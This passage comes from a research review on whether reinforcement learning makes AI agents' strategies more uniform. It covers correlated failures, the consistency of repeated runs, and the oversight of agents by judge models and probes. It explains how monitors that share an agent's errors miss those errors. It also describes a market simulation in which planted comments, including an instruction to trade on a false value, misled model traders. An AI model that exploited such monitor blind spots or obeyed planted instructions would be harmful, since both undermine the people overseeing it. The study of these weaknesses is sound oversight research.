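RL-Zero kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity, which looks like the best case for RL, but it changed the model's success rate very little. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

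One comparison at equal accuracy favors RL over imitation. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero mathematics model and a Think model with its written reasoning suppressed both solved about 49%, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. However, Think was trained to reason before answering, so suppressing its reasoning may have changed more than its accuracy.

The study also measures diversity over all answers and then over correct answers alone, to separate the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. Much of the apparent narrowing in code therefore came from the removal of faulty programs, although a separate comparison of program structure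 showed that Think's correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

All these figures describe the text of the final answers. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before taking the measurements, so two answers that reached the same result by different methods could look almost identical. Lee and colleagues showed that embeddings also mix differences in wording with differences in approach. The table is therefore better evidence of when answers became more alike than of how many strategies each model lost.

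### Learning one good move or all of them

Example runs often show only one solution to a task that has several. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, isolated the effect of showing one solution rather than all of them, using tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. A search program can list the best moves in each position of these games, so the acceptable alternatives are known. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, without RL, on either one best move per position or all of them, with the same positions and the same number of examples.

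A better player must lose some variety, because it stops making bad moves. To separate this necessary loss from the rest, the researchers calculated the highest entropy that a player of a given accuracy can have. If a position has n legal moves, k of them best, and the player chooses a best move with probability p, the maximum is

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. Suppose three of six legal moves are best. A player who moves at random has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A perfect player can still have 1.58 bits by choosing equally among the three best moves, while one who always makes the same best move has 0. Perfect play requires the loss of 1 bit, and the other 1.58 are unnecessary.

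The model trained on one move per position fell well below this maximum in the first few passes through the data, before it had learned to play well. The model trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the maximum throughout. It was often less accurate than the single-move model when it answered directly, but when it reasoned in writing first, it was as accurate on positions from the training data and still played more varied moves.

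Measured entropy falls short of the maximum partly because the researchers sampled only eight moves per position. Such a small sample underestimates the entropy of any varied player, by roughly 0.2 bits when three moves are equally likely. The underestimate is largest for the more varied model, so it can't explain why that model scored higher.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 did little to restore the lost variety. It increased the entropy of complete games about eight times as much in the starting model as in the model trained on single moves.

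Prompting alone also reduced variety. An automatically optimized prompt made the untrained model stronger but cut the number of distinct games it played against a simple opponent from 96 to 6 out of 200. Asking models to reason before moving lowered their entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving their play. If an RL study changes the prompt between its before and after measurements, researchers could therefore mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training.

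### Which tool habits survive RL

If SFT sets an agent's habits, the same RL should treat differently prepared agents differently. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. It can zoom in on part of an image or run Python code. They built three sets of 2,000 example runs, which differed in how many tool calls each tool-using example contained. All three sets included the same 500 runs without tools. After SFT, every agent went through identical RL with a reward only for correct answers:

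| Tool calls per tool-using example | Runs that used tools, before and after RL | Accuracy after RL | Effect of having tools, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.7% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | 67.7% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 66.2% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The last column is the agent's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. The three agents have almost the same accuracy, but RL removed most tool use from the two whose tools were making them much less accurate and slightly increased it in the one whose tools did little harm.

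Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of training. Let I be the share of runs on a question that use a tool, C the success rate of those runs and D the success rate of the others. Then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

The share of runs that use tools grows if those runs succeed more often than runs without tools, and shrinks if they succeed less often. If the success rates are equal, the share stays the same, so the model predicts no narrowing between equally good strategies.

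That prediction depends on the update rule. Hu and colleagues assume the equivalent of natural-gradient training, whereas under plain gradient ascent the more common of two equally good strategies would still become even more common.

A rough calculation suggests that the real training went further than this model predicts. Under the assumed rule, the share of runs on a question that use tools after training equals the share of successful runs that used them before training. Suppose the third agent's runs without tools succeeded 63.5% of the time, as the agent did with its tools switched off. Then tool-using runs supplied about 28% of its correct answers before RL, and tool use should have settled near that level instead of falling to 5%. The estimate pools many questions, and the test questions differ from the training questions, but the gap is large.

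The three sets of examples also differed in how much the agent reasoned before each tool call, from an average of 623 tokens in the first set to 161 in the third. Hu and colleagues selected the examples from the third set that had the most reasoning per call and repeated the training. Accuracy after RL was 69.8%, up from 66.2% with the full set, and having tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7.

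A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.4%, so the reasoning accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 3.5-point gain. The selection also didn't consistently restore tool use. On chart questions, the share of runs with a tool call fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. The better examples made the remaining tool use more helpful, but they didn't give the agent an even mix of strategies.

### Predicting what a command will do

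A change to SFT can also determine whether RL widens or reduces the range of tasks an agent can solve. The agents in *Don't Mask the Environment* type commands into a computer terminal and read the output. Standard SFT trains such an agent only to reproduce the reasoning and commands in the example runs. The paper introduces a variant, ActObs, which also trains the agent to predict the terminal's output. Both versions used the same 50,000 example runs, followed by the same RL. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results on 89 terminal tasks were:

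| | SFT on commands only | SFT on commands and output |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pass@1 during RL | +3.1 points | +3.1 points |
| Change in pass@16 during RL | −1.1 points | +4.5 points |
| Tasks solved in 16 attempts, before and after RL | 22 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Both agents improved equally on single attempts, but only the ActObs agent, which had learned to predict terminal output as well as commands, gained from repeated attempts. SFT on commands alone made the model worse than the base model at predicting terminal output. The researchers argue that a model trained on both commands and output keeps more alternatives open for RL. After RL, the ActObs agent did have higher entropy, mainly in the later parts of its commands, such as options and file paths.

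Raising the weight on predicting output from 0 to 1 increased coverage after RL (pass@8 rose from 21.0% to 23.6%) but reduced reliability (pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%). Making the standard agent sample more randomly, until its entropy matched that of the agent trained to predict output, did not produce the same gain in coverage.

After RL, the ActObs agent solved five tasks that the other agent missed and missed two that the other solved, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. In a 4-billion-parameter model, RL raised pass@16 by 1.1 points after either kind of SFT.

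The wider coverage also did not come from more strategies per task. Language-model judges that were not told how each agent was trained counted an average of 1.5 to 1.9 distinct strategies per solved task, with little difference between methods. The researchers reviewed 12 successful runs on tasks where the agents' results differed. In eight, the agent followed the same general procedure but made different mistakes from one attempt to the next. In two it tried different settings, and in two it simply persisted. On one task, the successful agent started a virtual machine with 128 megabytes of memory, then 512, then 1,024, until it worked.

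Repeated commands fell sharply under RL after both kinds of SFT, but this measures repetition within a run, not variety between runs.

### Recovering from mistakes

Agents that train over many turns also practice handling situations that follow their own errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train agents on multi-turn programming, function calling, database queries and a grid-navigation game. At every number of attempts tested, the trained agents were more likely than their starting models to succeed at least once. But in the mathematics and text-to-SQL experiments that found narrowing, the starting model sometimes overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts.

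To find the source of the gain, the researchers put a 4-billion-parameter model into the same situations before and after RL and sampled 16 actions from each version. The trained version chose better actions in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the navigation ones. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it did better in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the navigation ones. Continuing from such errors, the trained version completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the navigation tasks, while the starting model completed 22.9% and 38.6%.

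These results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, whose models often repeated a wrong answer after RL on single attempts, probably because that training gave them no practice at second attempts. A support agent trained over whole conversations could likewise learn to check the payment record again when a customer disputes a refund.

Recovery takes time, however. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, RL's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better. The researchers also did not count strategies, so an agent that responds to every error with the same reliable repair would do well on their tests despite having very little variety.

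Their probability analysis gives some support to the idea that RL reweights existing strategies. On terminal tasks, they compared the probabilities that each version of the model assigned to complete successful runs. RL raised the natural-log probability of even the starting model's own successes by about 26, so it had reinforced behavior the model already showed.

The trained model's successful runs had become more probable by about 228. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could hardly ever produce such runs, although each single action was plausible under it. But the calculation applies to the exact text of a run, including its reasoning. The effects of small changes in wording add up over a long run, so the figure could be 228 even if the starting model followed the same plan in other words.

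### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

The studies disagree partly because their models were in different states when RL started. An agent that SFT has already made uniform has little variety left to lose, and an agent that has learned to use tools badly will probably stop using them. The image agent that Kim and colleagues studied is harder to explain, because it stopped zooming in even though zooming worked about as well as not zooming. Hu and colleagues' equation can explain this only if the runs that zoomed succeeded less often early in training. If they succeeded equally often, the advantage of the more common strategy is a better explanation.

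How much RL improves the model may also matter. The search agent and the RL-Zero mathematics models kept most of their measured variety, and neither became much more likely to succeed in one attempt. Success rates rose much more in the experiments by Lee and colleagues and Moussa and colleagues, where correct approaches disappeared. This fits the theory, in which the split between good strategies becomes more uneven as failures become rarer, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause.

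Studies of multi-turn agents more often report wider coverage, possibly because of the type of task. On easy mathematics problems, one method often works nearly every time, so few failures occur during RL to discourage its overuse. In a long task, the agent meets situations that its usual opening does not resolve, and RL rewards it for having something else to try. Multi-turn agents can still narrow, and several almost completely stopped using a tool.

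Many of the results also measure different things. Coverage can widen while the number of strategies falls, as happened in the smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained. The terminal agents covered more tasks without using more strategies on each. None of the studies that found variety kept or widened counts the strategies in an agent's successful runs on the same task both before and after RL, the comparison that could most directly contradict the evidence of narrowing.

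Some of the lost variety had no value. When a model stops writing faulty programs or retrying a failed command, it becomes less varied, but it also improves. Tool use is harder to judge because its value can change during training. Two of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained used their tools so badly that dropping them helped. But the agent trained on better examples benefited from tools, so a strategy can be worth abandoning at one point in training and still be worth learning properly.

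## The case that uniform agents fail together

Suppose the shop's support agent checks the records in every duplicate-charge case, and the shop's bank then starts listing temporary card holds as completed charges in the payment record. The agent sees two charges and refunds one, giving away money the customer never paid. It does this in every run until someone notices. An agent that sometimes asked the customer first would make the mistake less often, because some customers would reply that the second charge had already disappeared.

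If every run uses the same strategy, anything that defeats that strategy will make every run fail. Checks that rely on independent attempts will also miss these failures. For example, a shop that runs the agent three times on each case, and pays only if all three runs agree, will find that they agree even when the strategy has failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of deploying many agents at once.

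How much this matters depends on how strongly failures correlate across runs and how much of that correlation would remain if the agent used several strategies.

### What repeated runs are worth

Failure correlation, written ρ, measures how much likelier one run is to fail when another has failed. If a single run fails with probability p, the chance that a second run fails after a first one has failed is

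p + ρ(1 − p).

If runs fail 10% of the time and their failures are uncorrelated, a second run still has a 10% chance of failing when the first one fails. That chance rises to 55% when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and to 100% when ρ is 1.

The correlation applies to runs that share something, such as the same task or the same day's software. If every pair among n such runs has the same correlation, the variance of their average failure rate is

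p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent runs. The second shows how much the correlation inflates it, so n correlated runs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.2, 100 runs are worth about 5. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. A shop that uses 100 independent runs to estimate a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With the correlated runs, the standard error is almost 14 points, so the estimate is nearly useless.

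A shop that runs the agent three times on each case wants to know something else, namely how often all three runs fail. If they are independent, this happens in 0.1% of cases. If they are correlated, the answer depends on more than ρ. One common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each case has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

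The chance that three runs all fail is then

a(a + 1)(a + 2) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2)].

With a failure rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the probability is about 3.9%, nearly 40 times the figure for independent runs.

A different model can have the same failure rate and the same ρ. Suppose that in half of all cases every run has the same outcome, and in the other half the runs are independent. Three runs then all fail in 5.05% of cases. The gap between the two models widens with more runs. With 100 runs, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.17% in the beta-binomial model but stays at 5% in the second model, because the agent fails every run in one case in 20. The second model is closer to the bank example, where running the same strategy again cannot succeed.

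### Hard tasks and shared strategies

Runs can also fail together because the task is hard. If the duplicate charge came from another company, the shop can't refund it, and an agent that has three strategies will fail with each of them. Greater variety reduces only the correlation that comes from runs sharing a strategy.

To separate the two sources, let q_s(x) be the chance that strategy s fails on task x, and w_s the share of runs that use it. A run on task x then fails with probability

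q(x) = Σ w_s q_s(x),

and the failure correlation between runs on the same task is

ρ = Var[q(x)] / (p(1 − p)),

where the variance is taken over tasks. Averaging over strategies smooths out a weakness that only one of them has, but it leaves a weakness that they all share.

Suppose 4% of duplicate-charge cases defeat both checking the records and asking first. Another 6% defeat only the first strategy, a different 6% defeat only the second, and everything else succeeds. One agent always checks the records, and another picks one of the two strategies at random in each run:

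| | Always checks the records | Uses each strategy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run fails | 10% | 10% |
| Three runs all fail | 10% | 5.5% |
| Three runs have mixed results | 0% | 9% |
| At least two of three runs fail | 10% | 10% |
| Failure correlation | 1 | 0.67 |

The varied agent fails just as often in a single run. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because in cases where the strategies give different answers, the vote is wrong half the time. But the varied agent's runs disagree in 9% of cases, and the shop can send those to a person. The uniform agent's runs never disagree, so all its failures go unnoticed.

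A researcher could measure the two sources of correlation separately by comparing pairs of runs that use the same strategy with pairs that use different strategies on the same task. In this example, two runs that both check the records have a correlation of 1, while a run that checks and a run that asks have a correlation of 0.33. The 0.33 reflects cases that are hard for both strategies, and the difference between the two figures reflects the shared strategy. None of the studies discussed below makes this comparison, so their correlations combine both sources.

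### Long runs tend to fail in different ways

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a pattern that seems to contradict the argument. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models each question at least 30 times and measured how consistent each model's errors were. The tests included multiple-choice questions and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks on which agents could work for up to 250 messages or one hour.

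The study divides error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not:

error = bias² + variance.

On the repair tasks, the researchers applied this decomposition to the unit tests that check the agent's code. If a test fails in a fraction q of runs, its error is q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q). A test that fails in every run therefore contributes only bias, while one that fails in half the runs contributes 0.25 to both squared bias and variance. Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

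For pass-or-fail outcomes, this measure has a simple relation to failure correlation. It equals the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed, so

error incoherence = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Across all tasks and models, error incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On the repair tasks, overall error also rose, which by itself would lower incoherence. The formula therefore implies that ρ was lower among tasks that took more actions. This means that when an agent failed a long task, another attempt was less likely to fail in the same place than one would expect from the overall failure rate and the correlation on short tasks.

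Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split the 30 runs at the median length and found much more incoherence in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. A larger model's errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

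An overseer who can repeat the work can average out random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini runs on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, up to the maximum of 32, while bias stayed the same. An agent that sends refunds can't use this method once it has sent the money, a limit the researchers acknowledge for irreversible actions in general.

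### Why uniform agents can still fail at random

An agent can fail in many different ways while following one strategy. Suppose the strategy can't work in 5% of cases, and in the others each step has a 1% chance of a slip that ruins the run:

| Steps in the run | Failure rate | Failure correlation | Cases that defeat every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 0.32 | 5% |
| 50 | 43% | 0.07 | 5% |

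The longer runs have a much lower failure correlation because slips now cause most of the failures, but the shared weakness is as large as before. Running the 50-step task ten times would almost eliminate failures from slips, but all ten runs would still fail in the 5% of cases that the strategy can't handle. A low failure correlation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has several strategies. The terminal agents in *Don't Mask the Environment* often followed the same general procedure in each attempt but made different mistakes.

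The Hot Mess study also compares short runs with long ones, rather than narrowed agents with varied ones. It includes base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 but compares only their accuracy, so it can't show whether RL made errors more or less consistent. Its models were available in the summer of 2025, and current agents complete much longer tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between length and inconsistency could come from the questions. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a multiple-choice question, while a long one can justify more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. This objection to the comparison within questions is reasonable. It is less convincing for software repair, where the agent has no list of answers to choose from, although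 some faults may still allow more wrong repairs than others.

In replies to another critical post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. One proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They distinguished it from how often a model errs and from whether its errors within a single run are related. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. In their summary of the study, they call the finding about long tasks their most robust and say that the relationship between model size and consistency depends on the experiment.

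The finding weakens one version of the argument. If most failures on long tasks are slips, a second run is a useful check even on an agent with one strategy. The remaining danger is a flaw that makes every attempt fail on a limited group of cases. An average over many kinds of task can easily hide such a flaw.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

An overseer can also use a different model to make the second attempt or to check the first. This helps only if the two models fail on different cases.

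Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the results of existing multiple-choice tests:

| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

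Models from the same company agreed with each other more often, as did models on HuggingFace with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. On Helm, a model from Google and a model from another developer, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

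Comparing the models with random choice exaggerates how alike they are. Test writers often include a wrong answer that looks right, and two unrelated models could both choose it. As with hard tasks, part of the agreement comes from the question. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so frequent agreement between them proves little. The adjusted measure is

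κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing.

Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

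The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which is the closest these comparisons come to finding an effect of training. But instruction tuning can include SFT, training on preferences and RL, so this doesn't show which stage is responsible. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model trained with RL from human feedback wrote code that varied less from one answer to the next. That result is about variety within one model, so it doesn't establish that different models' failures became more correlated.

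### When one model checks another

A model that shares an agent's mistakes is a poor overseer, because it will approve the wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as correct and marking other models against them. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A weak overseer of a strong agent may therefore raise many false alarms while missing the mistakes they share.

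Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 other models without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that the scores a judge gave correlated with the models' similarity to it, with a coefficient of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

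Similarity also matters when one model supplies the training data for another. In 12 pairs of models, a stronger student gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels on tasks where their errors differed. Adjusting for the gap in accuracy reduced the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35, so the initial difference in ability accounted for much of it. Goel and colleagues point out that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

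A study from November 2026 looks directly at mistakes that both the agent's model and its checker would accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

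The first term is the overlap one would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The researchers read each model's judgment from its text output and, separately, from its internal activations, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, a pair of models accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time on average, compared with the 5.4% expected if their errors were independent. The two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one, so a system that triggered human review only when they disagreed would have missed most of those mistakes.

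Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With this probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The paper attributes some of this to families represented by a single, less accurate model. Removing those families left joint acceptance unchanged with one probe and about one point lower across families with the other.

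The formula shows why correlation has such a limited effect. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering one checker's error rate to 15% gives 8.1%. Making an overseer slightly more accurate can therefore help as much as making it considerably more independent.

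The study also tests a way to find shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error. Depending on the dataset and the probe, it found between 5% and 77% of the shared errors. It works worst on models that answer consistently, so it is less useful for overseeing an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

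Panels of judges have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for correlated runs, that corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44.

None of these studies isolates the effect of RL. Kim, Garg and colleagues account for company, architecture, size and accuracy, but not for how each model was trained. Gorbett and colleagues compare finished models and switch off written reasoning in the models that have it. All three studies use short questions or claims, whereas a support agent acts over many steps. A direct test would compare the same model just before and after RL, measuring how often its failures coincide with those of a fixed overseer.

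### Asking copies to do something different

If two runs are likely to use the same strategy, an overseer could tell them to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 language models do this without communicating. Each task, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, had many valid answers.

When the instructions rewarded different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, the copies matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing.

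Pairing different models and raising the sampling temperature each reduced the agreement. Models also got better at avoiding one another's answers when the researchers told them to write a long list of valid answers and choose one at random. But people remained better at this than the models at every temperature tested.

The study suggests that an overseer should assign strategies rather than ask for variety, although naming a city is not a strategy for completing a task and the study doesn't compare models before and after RL. In the earlier example with two strategies, telling one run to check the records and another to ask the customer would produce mixed results in 12% of cases, and both runs would fail in only 4%. The agent must still be able to carry out both strategies competently. Agents that stopped using their tools during RL may have lost some of that skill, although no one has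 measured how much.

### Traders who read the same news

Correlated behavior can also affect a system in which many agents act at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with simulated traders in a market for a single asset. They divide each trader's action into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean across N traders is

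(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term vanishes as the number of traders grows. The formula is equivalent to the earlier one for correlated runs. In a test with seven models, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were used. An unlimited number of such traders would therefore reduce the variance about as much as two independent ones.

The seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability had more strongly correlated remainders, whereas coming from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views, so it isn't necessarily an error. Better models may agree more because they react to these less erratically.

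In the market simulation, each population consisted of random traders and copies of one language model. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models received accurate information, the price got closer to the true value as models replaced more of the random traders. Uniform behavior helped here because the models' shared judgment was right.

The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

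This is a clear example of agents failing together, but shared information caused it. Every trader saw the same false comments, which included an instruction to trade on the lower value. A market of varied models might have failed similarly if they had all treated the comments as true. Ross and colleagues similarly say that mixing model families removes the correlation due to shared training but not the correlation due to a shared environment. They mention RL from human feedback only as one possible reason why capable models behave alike, and they caution that the simulated market is much simpler than a real one.

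### Is one algorithm worse than many?

Philosophers and economists have debated a similar question about hiring. Critics call a market in which every firm relies on the same algorithm an "algorithmic monoculture", and they worry that an applicant whom the algorithm scores poorly will be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly with any sensible model.

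Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the exclusion objection fails. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. When firms do share one, the first firm's runner-up becomes the second firm's top candidate, because the winner is no longer available. Suppose two firms choose in turn among three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely. A given candidate misses out a third of the time either way, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share one and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations if they rank separately.

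This argument doesn't carry over well to support agents. A shop has no fixed number of refunds to give, so wrongly refusing one customer doesn't free up a refund for the next. If the agent's only strategy can't handle a customer's case, trying again won't help, and a second strategy would reduce the total number of customers who never get their money. Hedden and Raghavan accept that, similarly, if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, using several algorithms would get more people hired, because there would be more jobs.

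They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms of similar quality can correct one another's mistakes and try kinds of candidate that one algorithm would always pass over. They reply that a firm could combine the algorithms into one ensemble and have everyone use that. The ensemble would perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, though they are unsure whether it is practical to build.

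An agent with several strategies is a little like such an ensemble. On this view, the shop doesn't need to buy agents from three developers if its one agent can approach a case in three ways and compare the results. Choosing a strategy at random for each customer would not be enough, because the agent that did so in the earlier example failed in 10% of single runs, the same rate as the uniform agent.

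The hiring simulations also support the finding that accuracy can matter more than independence. In a version with one job per firm, firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected ones but also more correlated. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. A shop may therefore do better with a reliable agent that has one strategy than with a less reliable agent that has three, provided that it can find the cases where the single strategy fails. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that using a single algorithm may make such failures easier to find, since discrimination is simpler to trace when every decision comes from the same ranking.

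## The case that uniform agents are easier to oversee

A shop has only one routine to learn if its agent handles every duplicate charge the same way, by opening the order, opening the payment record and refunding the extra charge. If the agent gets a case right in testing, it should get the same case right next week. A run that refunds without opening the payment record is easy to spot. And if the routine treats temporary card holds as completed charges, one correction can fix every later run.

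*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two equally accurate models, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. It argues that developers can debug the first model or put guardrails around the tasks it can't do, but can't do this for the second.

Failures that repeat in every run also take fewer tests to find. If an agent fails a case in 20% of runs, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. If it fails every time, one run is enough, and the tester can use the other 13 on different cases. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, so any one of them would have exposed the problem. Hägele and colleagues found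 that errors repeat less from run to run on long tasks, so a single test is least informative there.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure three kinds of consistency by running each task several times. Outcome consistency is

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.04 if three of five succeed. The researchers want the measure to be independent of accuracy, but it isn't entirely. Apart from sampling error, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores 0.81, and one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Using only five runs also inflates low scores. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

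Trajectory consistency has two versions. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The other compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. In both versions, the score is 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs.

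The two versions can give different results for the support agent. One run might open the order, open the payment record and then refund the customer. Compared with this run, a second that opens the same two records in reverse before refunding scores 1 for its mix of actions and 0.33 for their order. A third that asks the customer, opens the order and refunds scores 0.67 for its mix and also 0.33 for its order. The order score is therefore the same for a trivial swap as for a change of strategy.

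Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs:

C_res = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean).

If the standard deviation of each resource's use is half its mean, the score is 0.61. When the score is low, it is hard to budget for an agent or to tell when the agent is using too much.

### Whether more capable agents are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Where a model allowed it, they set the sampling temperature to zero, so most deployed agents probably vary more than these did.

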